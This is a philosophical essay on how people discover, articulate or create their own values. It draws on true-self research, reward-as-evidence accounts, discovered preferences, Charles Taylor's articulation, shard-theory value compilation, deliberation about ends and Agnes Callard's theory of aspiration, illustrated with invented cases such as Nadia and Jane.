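Daniel may still have discovered something about himself. Approving of his attraction to Luke doesn't change whether he felt it in his student days. Knobe thinks that the ordinary idea of a true self includes a judgment about which lives are worth living. If Knobe is right, people who say that Daniel has found his true self may be claiming both that he has long had the attraction and that it is good.

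### Feelings as evidence about values

Daniel discovered his attraction partly by noticing how he felt when a particular colleague came into the room. John Wentworth and David Lorell propose a general account of this kind of learning in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges the Is-Ought Gap* (LessWrong, 2024). They begin with ordinary remarks. Someone who says they thought they wanted something, but tried it and found it dull, is admitting that they were wrong about their own values, not merely reporting that one urge has replaced another.

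But it is not obvious what could count as evidence for such a belief, since facts about how the world is do not by themselves settle how it ought to be. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the evidence is reward, the brain's signal that something is pleasant or unpleasant. In shard theory, rewards strengthen the thoughts that led to them. In Wentworth and Lorell's account, rewards also inform a person's beliefs about what they value.

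In one example, a person eats escamoles for the first time, enjoys the taste and concludes that they are good. Then she learns that they are ant larvae, imagines them squirming, feels disgusted and lowers her opinion. When she hears that they are very healthy, she feels nothing in particular, but she already believes that she values health, so her opinion rises again. Finally, she reflects that people are automatically averse to putting insects in their mouths. She would have felt disgusted whether or not eating larvae conflicted with her values, so her disgust is weak evidence of what she values, and she partly reverses the drop it caused in her opinion.

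Statisticians call this last step explaining away. With some invented numbers, suppose she starts out 50% sure that her values oppose eating larvae. She thinks she would feel disgust with a probability of 0.9 if they do and 0.3 if they do not. After feeling the disgust, she should revise her estimate:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

Then she remembers the automatic aversion, which makes disgust very likely either way, say 0.95 and 0.9. The same calculation now gives:

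(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.51

She is back almost where she began.

Daniel can reason like this about the disgust he feels when he sees two men kiss. His parents taught him that reaction, and he would have it whether or not he really objected. But Pierpont could have explained away his attraction to men just as easily, as a temptation that everybody has to resist. The model works for someone who already knows what is causing a feeling, but it is much less useful when people disagree about the cause.

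One LessWrong commenter raises a similar problem about drugs. Some users say a drug is wonderful and they want more of it, while others say it is interfering with their brain's rewards. The commenter suspects that people often start by disliking the idea of being drug users, perhaps for social reasons, and then decide the craving is not really theirs. Newman and colleagues' findings suggest that people judge others in much the same way.

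Other commenters asked what these beliefs about values refer to. One wanted to know where the values come from. Another pointed out that learning about something implies that there is a fact to learn, and doubted that people's desires converge on any such fact. Wentworth and Lorell agreed that this was the next question to answer. They suggested that some of our beliefs about our values might refer to something real and others to nothing, just as a belief about where my dog is refers to something only if I have a dog.

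*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, also on LessWrong, gives a fuller answer. It describes a television showing a computer-generated video of a strange object. The object exists only in the video, but viewers can still recognise it from one moment to the next, predict that a shiny spot will reappear, and notice a scratch they had missed. The pictures would be much harder to predict or summarise without the idea of a single object. Wentworth and Lorell think values are similar, with rewards in place of the pictures. A person has values to the extent that one consistent set of preferences compactly describes the rewards their brain receives. They accept that some people's rewards might not fit any such description, in which case those people's beliefs about their values would not refer to anything.

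This account distinguishes a change in someone's values from a change in their beliefs about those values. If pregnancy alters what a woman finds rewarding, a compact description needs one set of values before and another after, so her values have changed. But if a man who thinks he wants power finds that he hates trampling on others to get it, and realises that he would always have hated it, one set of values describes his whole life and he has only corrected a mistake. If men always had the same effect on Daniel, he has corrected a mistake too. Johansson and colleagues' participants look more like people whose preferences changed.

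However, the answer can depend on how one describes the person's life. A commenter gives the example of rats that dislike very salty food until they are short of salt, and then enjoy it. One could say that the rats' values changed, or that they valued keeping their bodies in balance all along. The authors reply that the better description is the one that summarises the rewards more compactly. This rule is clear, but nobody can yet record all of a person's rewards to apply it. Daniel could say that he always wanted to love men, or that he always wanted closeness and came to want it from men. He would have only his memories to help him choose between these descriptions.

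Under the definition, a person can also discover a value that other people created. A commenter imagines a child who grows up among hard-working peers and comes to feel good about doing her duty, though with different parents she might have learned to love puzzles. If her rewards consistently favour duty, duty is one of her values on Wentworth and Lorell's definition, and she can find this out later. Daniel's pleasure in pleasing his parents would count in the same way as his attraction to men. The definition therefore supports Millman's view that both sides of Pierpont's conflict were really his, but it doesn't determine which he should have acted on.

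### Discovered and inherent preferences

Economists have argued about similar questions since experiments cast doubt on their usual assumption that people know what they want. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the experiments were at fault and ran their own in 1979, but found the same pattern. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when someone asks for one, and that the way they are asked affects which preference they construct.

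In 1996 Plott proposed an alternative, the discovered preference hypothesis. He argued that people have consistent preferences but must discover them through practice, with real rewards and clear feedback. At first they respond impulsively and their choices look inconsistent, but with experience their choices become steadier and closer to what they prefer. Eventually they also learn to take account of how sensible other people's choices are. On this view, the students in Ariely and colleagues' study, whose social security numbers influenced how they priced wine, had not yet had enough practice buying it.

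John List's 2003 research on sports memorabilia collectors gives the hypothesis some support. People are often reluctant to trade something they have just been given for something of similar value, even when it was chosen at random. List found that ordinary collectors showed this reluctance much more than experienced dealers. But dealers may have learned a habit of trading without learning anything about what they like. And if practice makes choices more consistent, this could be because people are discovering a preference or forming one, as Omar did when he kept returning to the birds.

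In *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008), the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson argued that people have inherent preferences, which can lie dormant until they experience the thing in question. He accepted that people often construct preferences, but he thought researchers had exaggerated this by concentrating on situations in which small changes to the options or the question sway people's choices. A shopper choosing between soft, medium and firm pillows might pick the medium one only because it is in the middle, and might have picked the firm one if the shop had also stocked an extra-firm one. But after she has slept on the pillow for a week, whether she likes it will depend much more on whether her neck hurts than on which other pillows the shop stocked.

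An inherent preference in this sense is a disposition to like something, which a person can have without yet wanting it. A firm pillow may suit the shopper's neck even if she has never heard of one. When she discovers this preference, she learns what she would like if she tried it, whereas Daniel learned what he had already felt. Inherent preferences are easier to believe in for pillows than for causes or ways of life, because a different upbringing would change a person's ideals much more than their body.

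## Putting unclear concerns into words and reasoning about ends

Many of the things people care about are too vague to try out the way a shopper tries a pillow by sleeping on it. People first have to work out what they care about. Suppose Nadia nursed for fifteen years and then became a ward manager. A year later she keeps snapping at Beth, a friend who still nurses. At first she thinks Beth's careless paperwork annoys her. Then she decides that she envies Beth, and feels ashamed. One evening her husband asks whether she simply misses nursing, and she feels sure at once that she does.

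She may have recognised a longing she had felt all year, or his question may have turned a vague discontent into a longing. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor thought that putting a concern into words usually involves some of both.

### Judging one's own desires

Taylor set out his view in "Responsibility for Self" (1976), which he revised as "What Is Human Agency?" (1985). He starts from Harry Frankfurt's point that people have desires about their own desires, and adds a distinction between weak and strong evaluation, which Meijer (2018) explains in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*. In weak evaluation, a person only asks which of two things they want more, or how to get both, as when they choose between vanilla and strawberry ice cream. In strong evaluation, they judge the desires themselves as higher or lower, noble or base, profound or superficial. Meijer imagines someone eating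 ice cream on a beach who sees a child drowning. This person wants to save the child, and would also think much less of themselves if they preferred to finish the ice cream.

A person can evaluate the same desire in either way. Taylor discusses someone who wants to stop eating rich desserts. He may be worried about his cholesterol, or he may think it undignified to be unable to control his appetite. Nadia's three explanations also differ in this respect. A manager can be proud of caring about careless paperwork, and missing one's patients is honourable, but she thinks envy of a friend is petty. Nadia therefore has a motive to prefer some explanations to others, whichever is true.

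Taylor claimed that nobody could be a full human agent without strong evaluation. The philosopher Owen Flanagan objected that normal people scratch their itches and often plan their holidays without any thought of higher and lower. He added that if the term covers every judgement of better and worse, it will include a woman convinced that her taste in clothes is superior. Meijer answers that Taylor never thought every choice involved strong evaluation and was happy to include judgements of style. Arto Laitinen, in *Human agents as strong evaluators* (2008), defends the claim that a person with no standards for strong evaluation would be in crisis. This is hard to test because almost everyone has some. But Taylor's account of how people put their concerns into words needs only the weaker claim that people often judge their desires as higher or lower.

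In *Sources of the Self* (1989), Taylor described the standards people judge by as independent of their desires and choices, and in 2011 he argued that people who make strong evaluations claim to track some truth. According to Meijer, he came to regret the word "evaluation" because it suggests that we create our values and that they ultimately rest on a choice made for no reason, a view he criticised in Sartre. But Chrzanowska points out in *Who am I?* that Taylor also thought distinctions of worth depend on people articulating them. These claims are compatible if words affect which distinctions a person can notice and care about. A boy who has never come across the idea of pettiness, for example, cannot be ashamed of being petty, even if pettiness was a fault all along.

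### How a description can change what it describes

Articulation, in Taylor's sense, means putting an unclear concern into words. Carrigan (2013), in *So what is it I'm trying to say exactly?*, quotes the passage in which Taylor contrasts articulation with ordinary description. Calling a table brown doesn't change the table, but finding words for something we had only confusedly wanted shapes our sense of what we want.

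While finishing his doctorate, the sociologist Carrigan noticed that each attempt to say what his thesis was about gave him a firmer grip on it. He had plenty of ideas, but he struggled for years to put the thesis into words. He thinks the attempts also changed the idea. He quotes one of Carl Rogers's clients, who compared his own creative work to a developing photograph, whose hazy outline becomes clear all over. The comparison fits discovery better than it fits Carrigan's own account, because the picture is already fixed on the film before anyone develops it.

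In "Interpretation and the Sciences of Man" (1971), Taylor argues that finding words for a feeling can change what we are able to feel. Someone who reads a powerful novel may learn of an emotion they had not been aware of, and we cannot separate their new ability to identify it from a new ability to feel it. Words therefore do more than label feelings that would be there without them. But Taylor also denies that thinking we feel something is enough to make it true. We cannot force just any new description on ourselves, and some descriptions we gladly accept are self-deceiving or wrong.

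His two claims may seem to conflict, because it is not obvious how a description that alters a feeling could also misdescribe it. Nadia's case suggests that we can resolve this by separating what came before she found the words from what came after.

If she had concluded that she envied Beth, she would probably have started to avoid her, compared their salaries and looked for signs that Beth was unhappy too, and within a few months she might really have been envious. Instead she concludes that she misses nursing. She begins to notice how often she stops at a patient's bed on her way to a meeting. Her irritation with Beth fades, and she now feels something more like homesickness. She asks to spend one day a week on the ward. Describing her feelings this way has changed what she feels and does, but it cannot have changed what she felt in the year before her husband spoke, so the description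 could still be wrong about that year even if it fits the next one well.

### What makes one wording more faithful

Taylor could have said more about how to tell a good articulation from a bad one. In *Moral Articulacy*, Scripter (2013) complains that Taylor leaves the whole notion "woefully under-articulated". In "What Is Human Agency?" Taylor writes that a person articulating something tries to be faithful to a largely unspoken sense of what is important. One of his examples is a 44-year-old teacher tempted to leave his job and work in Nepal. In some moods the man thinks he needs courage to escape a deadening routine, and in others he thinks the idea of leaving is adolescent nonsense. Both descriptions make sense of the temptation, but each makes the other look like an evasion.

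Like Daniel, who would do best to look for an old diary, Nadia needs evidence from before she put her concern into words. She could look at the messages she sent her sister that year. Suppose they show that another nurse, Martin, kept worse records than Beth and that Nadia never minded. They also show that Nadia was delighted when Beth won a hospital award, and organised the party, and that she complained about Beth mostly on days when Beth had told her about a patient. This evidence counts against the paperwork explanation. Envy explains it better, but doesn't fit Nadia's delight at the award unless she envied Beth's days on the ward, which is very close to missing them.

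A false description can also take effort to maintain. To keep believing the paperwork explanation, Nadia would have to keep overlooking Martin's paperwork. Taylor thought that errors about oneself are often more than a lack of information, and can involve bad faith or repressing a feeling. But a true description can be uncomfortable too, so discomfort is only a weak sign that a description is false.

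A description can be faithful to a feeling that is unwarranted. Jonathan Lear, reviewing Taylor's papers in the London Review of Books, explains that on Taylor's view people can feel shame where nothing is shameful. Nadia was ashamed in the weeks when she believed she envied Beth, but if she felt no envy, she had nothing to be ashamed of. Lear also doubts Taylor has shown that science cannot explain such feelings, because Taylor argues mostly against crude theories. A scientific account of colour helps people who see colours to understand them, and Lear thinks a scientific account of shame might do the same for people who feel it. If so, outside evidence such as Nadia's messages can help to test an articulation, though only someone who understands envy would know what to look for.

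Often several descriptions of a concern will fit the evidence. "I miss nursing" fits Nadia's year well, but so does "I miss being needed". The first suggests a day on the ward, and the second might lead her to foster a child. If nothing in her past favours either description, whichever she adopts will probably become truer as she acts on it. To that extent she is creating a value, though what she has discovered limits which value she can create.

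### Compiling tendencies into a stated value

Thane Ruthenis reached a similar conclusion from a very different direction in the online essay *Value Formation* (2022). The essay develops shard theory, partly to predict how AI systems might come to have goals. In this model, a person starts with the tendencies that shard theory describes, none of which comes with a stated purpose. The person also has what Ruthenis calls general-purpose search, a planner that can work out how to reach almost any goal.

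The planner cannot inspect the tendencies directly, so it infers what each one is aiming at from when it becomes active, which others it conflicts with, and how it responds to imagined situations. The planner then looks for some further thing that several of these aims have in common and adopts it as a goal in their place. Ruthenis calls this value compilation and thinks people do it consciously.

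One of Ruthenis's examples is a vain man who grew up rich and learned to love expensive cars and silk pillows. As an adult, he concludes that he really values high status. He would now happily trade the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne, which would have made no sense to him as a child. Tendencies with nothing obvious in common, such as a taste in fruit and an opinion about commas, stay separate. When two goals conflict, the planner may break one back down into its parts. A smoker who also values his health might realise that he smokes partly to relax and partly to feel cool, and find that a stylish fidget toy serves both purposes.

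The same tendencies can produce different values. Suppose someone enjoys looking at pictures of spiders and reading about them, but wants to run away when one is near. If she lives where spiders are rare, she rarely feels the urge to run, and she concludes that she likes spiders. If she then moves to a country full of them, she may decide that she likes them from a distance. Had she grown up there, she might have concluded that they are interesting but frightening. Ruthenis accepts that several different values can fairly represent the same starting tendencies.

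The result can still be invalid, because the planner can misread a tendency or adopt a ready-made ideology instead of working out values from those tendencies. Ruthenis thinks people who suspect a mistake can return to their original urges and compile them again.

The model offers a mechanism for Taylor's claim that putting a concern into words changes it. Ruthenis suggests that when people act on a compiled value, they develop a new tendency around it, and the older tendencies may die out as the new one takes over their rewards. After twenty years of pursuing status, the vain man may no longer care how a pillow feels. This also makes mistakes harder to correct than Ruthenis implies, because by the time the man has doubts, the urges he would need to examine may be gone.

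The model resembles tsvibt's account of imputed goals and has some of the same weaknesses. Nobody has tested it, and it is unclear which tendencies should count. Ruthenis reluctantly accepts even a habit of folding blankets a certain way as a candidate for a value, though a very weak one. The model also has little room for strong evaluation. Its tendencies differ in strength, and some can block a line of thought, such as one that would end in hating one's friends. But the vain man might find his love of status contemptible, and he would not seem to be expressing a stronger urge of another kind.

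### Working out what a vague end amounts to

Once Nadia has put her concern into words, she still has to decide how much of her life to give it. Her day on the ward would be a Saturday, and she also wants a good family life. Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about what contributes to our ends, not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. David Hume held that reason alone cannot motivate anyone. Many philosophers have concluded that people can reason about how to get what they ultimately want, but not about what to want. Kolnai (1962) argued against this tradition in *Deliberation is of Ends*.

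David Wiggins, writing in the 1970s, thought readers had misunderstood what Aristotle meant by contributing to an end. Something can contribute to an end by causing it, as a drug relieves pain, or by being part of it, as a good conversation is part of a pleasant evening. A person who wants a pleasant evening or a satisfying career usually has only a vague idea of what that would be. They must make some progress in deciding what would count as one before they can look for the means.

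Henry Richardson developed this idea into a full theory in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). To specify an end is to replace it with one that gives more detail about what, when, how or for whom, such that anyone who achieves the new end also achieves the original. For example, deciding that a good family life includes eating together without hurrying is a specification of that end, while buying a bigger dining table is a means to it.

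Nadia might start with the idea that everyone should be at home at weekends, which would rule out the ward. Then she remembers her own father, who was at home every evening and watched television in silence. She never thought that was a good family life, so being at home cannot be enough. She remembers envying friends who told their parents when something was wrong. She now specifies her end as a family in which each child has a parent's full attention at some time every week and feels able to bring bad news. This is compatible with working on Saturdays, and she can start to think about means, such as walking her daughter to swimming on Sundays. A month later, her daughter says she wants Nadia to watch her Saturday matches. Nadia had left out turning up for things that matter to the children, so she revises the end again and asks to work a different day.

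Nadia risks defining a good family life as whatever suits her rota. In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Richardson asks how people can avoid specifying their ends arbitrarily, and he draws on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom to answer. His later theory relies heavily on coherence, meaning that a good specification fits the person's other ends and considered judgements and helps make sense of them. Nadia's memory of her father counts against her first attempt because it shows that this attempt does not match what she already thinks about families. She might also ask whether she would accept a convenient definition if her sister offered it as an excuse.

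Coherence has limits as a test. A man who expects obedience from his wife and children may specify a good family life in a way that fits everything else he believes. Coherence may also leave several options open, as with the descriptions of Nadia's year. A different mother with the same vague end might reasonably have decided that large, noisy weekends with cousins mattered more. Richardson argues in his chapter *Ultimate ends* that deliberation can lead a person to adopt even an ultimate end, one valued only for its own sake. Even if he is right, two people who deliberate equally well may adopt different ultimate ends.

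### Ends that people meet by acquiring other ends

Specification requires an end to work on. Nadia's son Karim, who is eighteen, does not yet have one. He wants to do something worthwhile with his life but has no idea what. In "Choosing Ends" (1994), David Schmidtz calls such wishes maieutic ends, from the Greek for midwifery. A person achieves a maieutic end by coming to have other ends. Karim will achieve his when he comes to care about some work.

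This helps with a puzzle about choosing final ends. If Karim has no reason for his choice, it looks arbitrary. If he chooses boatbuilding because it will give him something to live for, he seems to value boats only as a means. Schmidtz answers that the reason for taking up an end can differ from the reason for pursuing it. Karim may take up boatbuilding because he needs something to care about, but it will meet that need only if he comes to care about the boats themselves. If he went on building them only to meet the need, he would still have nothing he cared about for its own sake.

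Karim cannot simply decide to care about a kind of work. He can apply for an apprenticeship and then find out whether he starts to care. The maieutic end also gives him little guidance about which work to choose. It gives him a reason to prefer work that can absorb him for years over work he would soon exhaust, but he could also meet it by joining a gang. He needs some other way to judge whether an end is worth having.

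### Learning from experience what is worth wanting

Elijah Millgram argues in *Practical Induction* (1997) that people can learn from experience what is worth pursuing, much as they learn general facts. Just as someone who has seen many swans can draw a conclusion about swans in general, someone who has found several things of one kind worthwhile can conclude that things of that kind are worth pursuing.

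Suppose the hospital asks Nadia to teach six student nurses how to talk to frightened patients. She expects a chore but comes away cheerful. She teaches another small group about pain relief and enjoys that too. Then she lectures to two hundred people and feels flat. She concludes that teaching small groups is worth doing, and for that reason she accepts a post as a mentor. If mentoring turns out to be dull, she will have to revise her conclusion.

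In Millgram's account, pleasure is a sign that something is worth wanting, and it need not be the person's goal. Nadia is not teaching in order to feel cheerful. Wentworth and Lorell also treat rewards as evidence, but of what a person already values. Nadia's good mood after the first class could be evidence of what she already values or of what is worth valuing.

Millgram argues that people need this kind of learning because their circumstances change. Nobody could have given Nadia, as a child, the right desires about mentoring nurses. A person who could only pursue ends fixed in advance would do badly in any new job or country, and could not learn why.

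The comparison with swans is imperfect because other people can check a swan's colour, but it is less clear what would show that an activity that reliably pleases someone is not worth pursuing. The first class may have pleased Nadia only because it was new, and further classes may create the taste for teaching that they seem to reveal. Millgram's method still gives her better grounds than she would have without it, especially when she remembers the lecture that went flat.

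### Whether reasoning only unfolds what was already wanted

A follower of Hume can object that in all these cases reasoning about ends only serves desires that were there from the start. On this view, Nadia already wanted a good family life and worked out what it required. Karim already wanted something to live for. Nadia could enjoy teaching only because she was already the sort of person who would.

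The objection combines two claims. The first is that people can reason their way to a new end only if something already moves them. This is plausible and consistent with specification, since Nadia relied at every step on her memories and other things she cared about. The second is that the old desires already contained the new end, which doesn't follow from the first. Nadia's wish for a good family life was equally compatible with noisy weekends full of cousins, so it cannot have contained the particular end she reached.

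Bernard Williams defended something like the first claim in "Internal and External Reasons" (1980), and his version shows how little the second adds. He held that a person has a reason to do something only if they could reach a motive for doing it from their existing motives by what he later called a sound deliberative route. The route must not depend on false beliefs. In his example, a man who wants a gin and tonic mistakes the petrol in front of him for gin. He wants to mix it with tonic and drink it, but he has no reason to do so.

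Williams counted a person's loyalties, projects, patterns of emotional reaction and dispositions to evaluate things among their existing motives, along with their desires. He also meant more by deliberation than finding means to ends. It can include working out what would make an evening entertaining, which is the kind of problem Wiggins discussed, and imagining things. By vividly imagining what something would be like, a person may acquire a new desire for it or lose an old one.

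Imagination makes it hard to say where a person's existing motives end. Suppose Nadia imagines her daughter at thirty, describing her childhood to a friend, and finds that she now wants to be at the matches for their own sake. Someone could say that this desire was implicit in her love for her daughter, and that reasoning only brings out desires a person already has. That claim is false of Nadia if "implicit" covers only what her earlier desires strictly required. It could be defended by also counting whatever a person might come to want by imagining things, but then almost any new end would be implicit beforehand, and the claim would have very little content.

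Williams's condition still rules out some claims about what a person has reason to do. He discusses Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character whose family insist that he join the army because his ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If he cannot reason soundly from his motives to wanting to enlist, then according to Williams he has no reason to enlist, whatever his family say. They may think him ungrateful or a coward, but he is not reasoning badly.

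Suppose, however, that an old soldier tells Owen about the friends he made in his regiment, and army life begins to attract Owen. He may have imagined something true about the army that he had refused to consider, or a good storyteller may have carried him away. Williams accepted that rational deliberation has no precise boundary, and so in some cases there is no precise answer to whether a person had a reason. John McDowell later objected that people sometimes come to see a real reason that they could not have reasoned their way to beforehand, through something more like a conversion. A year in barracks might bring Owen to see such a reason, or it might only get him used to army life.

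## Working towards a value one does not yet have

Unlike Owen Wingrave, who did not want to value army life, some people want to come to value something and start working towards it before they can say what is good about it. Agnes Callard began a doctorate in classics in her early twenties. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard (2017) recalls that, if asked what she hoped to gain, she would have said something vague about a fulfilling life. She translated thousands of pages, composed Greek prose in the style of Herodotus, and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. She was trying to come to like classics, rather than sampling it as one might sample a new flavour of ice cream.

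Callard uses "aspiration" to mean working to acquire a value whose worth one does not yet fully grasp. She thinks that it is common and that people do it when they go to college, take up a career or start a family. But there is an argument that nobody can create a value in themselves.

### The dilemma

In 1994 the philosopher Galen Strawson argued that nobody is truly responsible for what they do, because nobody makes the character their actions come from. Callard adapts his argument to values. If a new value follows from the values a person already has, the person has only worked out the consequences of what they already valued and has made nothing new. If it does not follow, it came by accident or from outside, so the change was not the person's own doing.

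She illustrates this with an end, E, and a means, M. Someone who values E sees that M is the way to get it, and so comes to value M. That is not self-creation, because she has found a means without changing her ends. Suppose instead that she used to hate M. Getting over the hatred looks like a real change, but we need to know why she accepted M instead of giving up E. If she cared about E more than she hated M, her old values decided the matter. If nothing decided it, she changed on a whim, and she was lucky if the result was good.

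One of Callard's own changes fits this pattern. She was a vegetarian when she visited relatives in Hungary, and she came to think that refusing their food made her a bad guest. She started eating meat and even tried to enjoy it. Hospitality was her E and eating meat was her M. She could have stopped caring about being a good guest instead, but presumably hospitality mattered more to her than vegetarianism.

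We can then ask how she came to value hospitality, and there are the same two possible answers. If she derived it from an earlier value, we can ask about that one. Callard points out that the further back we go in a person's life, the less able the self is to create anything, until there is no self left. The same problem arises with Jean-Paul Sartre's young man, who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Resistance. If he cares deeply about both, his choice develops a concern he already had, and we still have to explain where that concern came from.

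The dilemma leaves out cases like Nadia's. When she worked out what she meant by a good family life, her earlier values did not require the answer she reached, but she did not reach it by accident either. A defender of Strawson can reply that she already cared about her family, and ask how she came to do so. That is a fair question, but it only challenges the idea that she created all of her values, and she could still have created some of them. Callard wants to show something more ambitious than Nadia's case does, that people can work their way to caring about things that nothing in their earlier values committed them to.

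### Why approval and training are not enough

Callard argues that a person cannot create a value by endorsing it, because people endorse things on the basis of values they already have. Suppose a woman values only honesty, friendship and adventure. If she asks whether honesty is worth valuing, her own love of honesty will influence the answer. She can try to set it aside by asking whether someone who cared only about friendship and adventure should also care about honesty. But even if the answer is no, it doesn't apply to her, because she is not that person. She can also check how well her values fit together, but, like the feminist who felt no enthusiasm for activism, she may conclude that she ought to value something and still not value it.

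Someone who does not yet have a value could try to change her feelings. Callard calls this self-cultivation when the change serves a value the person already has. Someone who values health, for example, might join a gym in the hope of coming to like exercise. Here the earlier self directs the later one, sometimes for good reason. A smoker who decides on Sunday to quit is thinking more clearly than he will be on Tuesday with a cigarette in front of him, so he should stick to Sunday's decision. But a woman who does not yet appreciate music has no such advantage over the music-lover she may become. She could claim authority only because she came first, and an even earlier self could claim authority over her for the same reason.

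Philosophers often compare the self to Otto Neurath's boat, which its sailors must rebuild at sea, because nobody can step outside all their values to remake them. Callard accepts this, but she points out that the sailors could change the boat's shape as they rebuild it, turning a rowing boat into a warship plank by plank.

### A reason with two faces

Callard's main example is a student in a music appreciation class. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, calls her Jane and compares her with Brad, who only wants a good grade. Jane wants a good grade too, but unlike Brad, she would refuse any way of getting one that did not help her to appreciate music. Because she does not love music yet, she promises herself chocolate if she listens for a bit longer, pinches herself to stay awake, and arranges to meet a friend at the concert hall so that she cannot back out and go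 to the cinema.

Jane cannot give a short, fully honest answer when someone asks why she is listening to a symphony. If she says that music is worth hearing for its own sake, she claims a love of it that she lacks, and if she says that she wants the grade, she gives Brad's reason rather than her own. She cannot give both reasons, as someone might say they went to a shop for milk and for the walk, because a person who fully had both would already love music and would not need the class.

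Callard concludes that Jane acts on one reason with two faces. The near face is whatever appeals to her now, such as the grade, the chocolate or her teacher's praise. The far face is the worth of music as she will understand it if she succeeds. Callard calls such a reason proleptic, from a Greek word for anticipation. *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), which introduced the idea, also considers what it implies for views like Bernard Williams's that tie reasons to sound deliberation. Jane can't come to love music by deliberation alone, because she has to spend months listening to it.

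Unlike Nadia, Jane has to act in order to learn what she doesn't yet know. Nadia had only a vague idea of a good family life, but it was enough to act on, and she could have worked out the details first. Jane's uncertainty also affects everything she does for the class. She can say that she is buying a bus pass to get there, but if pressed, she will admit that she doesn't fully know why she is going.

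This is why Jane depends so much on other people. A patient can get well by leaving medicine to the doctor, but Jane has to come to appreciate music herself. She relies on her teacher's judgement at first and then gradually less, like a child learning to ride a bicycle.

### The later self as the standard

In self-cultivation the earlier self decides what the later one should be, but in aspiration, according to Callard, the later self sets the standard for the earlier one. Jane looks up to the music-lover she hopes to become and tries to understand her. Jane does not approve of this later self in advance, but hopes that she will one day approve of what Jane is doing now.

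Callard thinks this reversal meets both of Strawson's demands. Jane's love of music is new, because her earlier values did not require it. It is also not an accident, because her earlier efforts are connected to it as imperfect attempts at something she later does properly. The demands conflict only if we assume that the connection must start from the old values.

Callard distinguishes causal from normative dependence to answer the worry that, on her account, the future causes the past. One thing depends causally on another if the other helped bring it about. It depends normatively on another if standards of good and bad apply to it because they first apply to the other. For example, some followers of Immanuel Kant think actions are good because of the intentions behind them, while some followers of Aristotle think intentions are good because they come from the kind of character that leads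 to good actions. They disagree about where goodness starts, but both can accept that the intention comes first and causes the action.

Jane's partial grasp of music leads her to listen, and listening leads to a fuller grasp, which is what makes her early reason for listening a good one. Similarly, writing wobbly letters leads a child to fluent handwriting, and we judge the letters by how close they come to it.

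Callard argues that Jane's guide is her later self and not simply the music, even if the music was worth hearing all along. Callard's reason is that pinching oneself to stay awake is not a way of appreciating music. It counts as a response to music only because it is a step towards listening without pinching, so we cannot explain it without mentioning the later listener.

Callard is right that we need the later Jane to make sense of what she is doing now, but it doesn't follow that the later Jane sets the standard. Suppose a charming teacher brings her to adore a dull composer. Her later self will approve of every hour she spent, though she has learned the wrong thing. Callard could say that the standard is the person Jane was trying to become, who may differ from the person she becomes. But then something else has to determine who that person is, and the obvious candidate is the worth of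 the music. Callard's own history suggests the same. She describes her career as a classicist as brief and doomed, so the classicist she was trying to become never existed. Her translations could still be good or bad, because they could be judged against the Greek.

Aspirants also pay a lot of attention to themselves. If a woman who is trying to become kind hurts a friend, she may be too worried about her own progress to notice how much the friend is suffering. Callard accepts this. The woman is trying to become kind because she is not yet fully kind.

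### Whether ordinary reasons would do

Katsafanas agrees that people work to acquire new values, but he doubts that we need a new kind of reason to explain it. He gives the example of running, which he once hated but wanted to enjoy. He kept going because he liked being outside, clearing his mind and having a challenge. As running became easier, he had less reason not to do it, and he began to notice pleasures he had not known about, such as persisting despite the pain. Eventually he loved running for itself. At every stage he had reasons he could understand, and only the balance between them changed.

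He also denies that having inseparable parts makes a reason special. A skilled athlete wants to win, but he also wants opponents who might beat him. Filling his socks with stones would make winning harder but wouldn't satisfy him, and neither would defeating children. His two wishes combine into a wish for difficult but beatable opponents, which nobody finds mysterious. Jane is also not unusual in being unable to say exactly what she wants. She can say that music seems valuable to her, that people she respects love it, and that she would like to understand why, which is already a good reason to take a class.

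Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, objects that Callard's aspirants have no real desire for what they pursue, only an intellectual respect for it. Many beginners do have such a desire. A student who loves one tune in a symphony has an ordinary motive to hear the rest, and does not need a reward such as chocolate for listening.

Callard would answer that explaining each step separately leaves out what the steps are for. If Jane listened to one opera for chocolate and another to please a friend, she might end up loving music without aiming to. This is true, but Katsafanas allows that Jane aims at understanding music, and he does not need a proleptic reason to explain that aim. Callard might also class Katsafanas's running as self-cultivation, since he knew from the start some of what he liked about it. But he came to love parts of it he had not known about. His love of running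 was new and his earlier desires did not require it, yet he brought it about on purpose. If that is a fair description, people can escape Strawson's dilemma without proleptic reasons.

Callard expects this kind of resistance. In her 2017 essay, she writes that a stubborn critic can always say her faint early appreciation of classics explains the rest, just as hospitality explains why she began eating meat. She therefore turns to a liberal arts education, an example she thinks is harder to redescribe. In her view, students come to college partly to learn what to want, and nobody else can do this for them. She considers them unlike shoppers, who arrive knowing what they want, and unlike small children, whose teachers know what is good for them and simply change them.

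Some students know what they want, but many others fit Callard's description, and they show that people can set out without knowing what they will gain. It is harder to say how much of the change is the student's work and how much is the teacher's. Callard's best teacher often answered a student's remark with only "Another sentence", and Callard was surprised to find that she had one. According to *Philosophy Not Working for You?* in Miller's Book Review, her more recent book, *Open Socrates* (2025), extends her inquiry by examining how Socratic questioning can sustain a person's moral development.

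### Bad ends and failed attempts

Suppose a sixteen-year-old boy admires a local gang. He copies an older member, makes himself laugh at things that sicken him, and looks forward to the day when violence comes easily to him. His efforts could feel to him much as Jane's feel to her.

In her chapter *Self-Creation and Responsibility*, Callard argues that a boy who wants to become a gangster is not aspiring. She considers aspiration a kind of learning, and she thinks being a gangster has no worth for him to learn. He may have ambition, which in her sense means making large changes in the world without learning why one is making them. She concludes that people are responsible for their good values to the extent that they aspired to them, and for their bad ones to the extent that they were at fault for not aspiring to something better.

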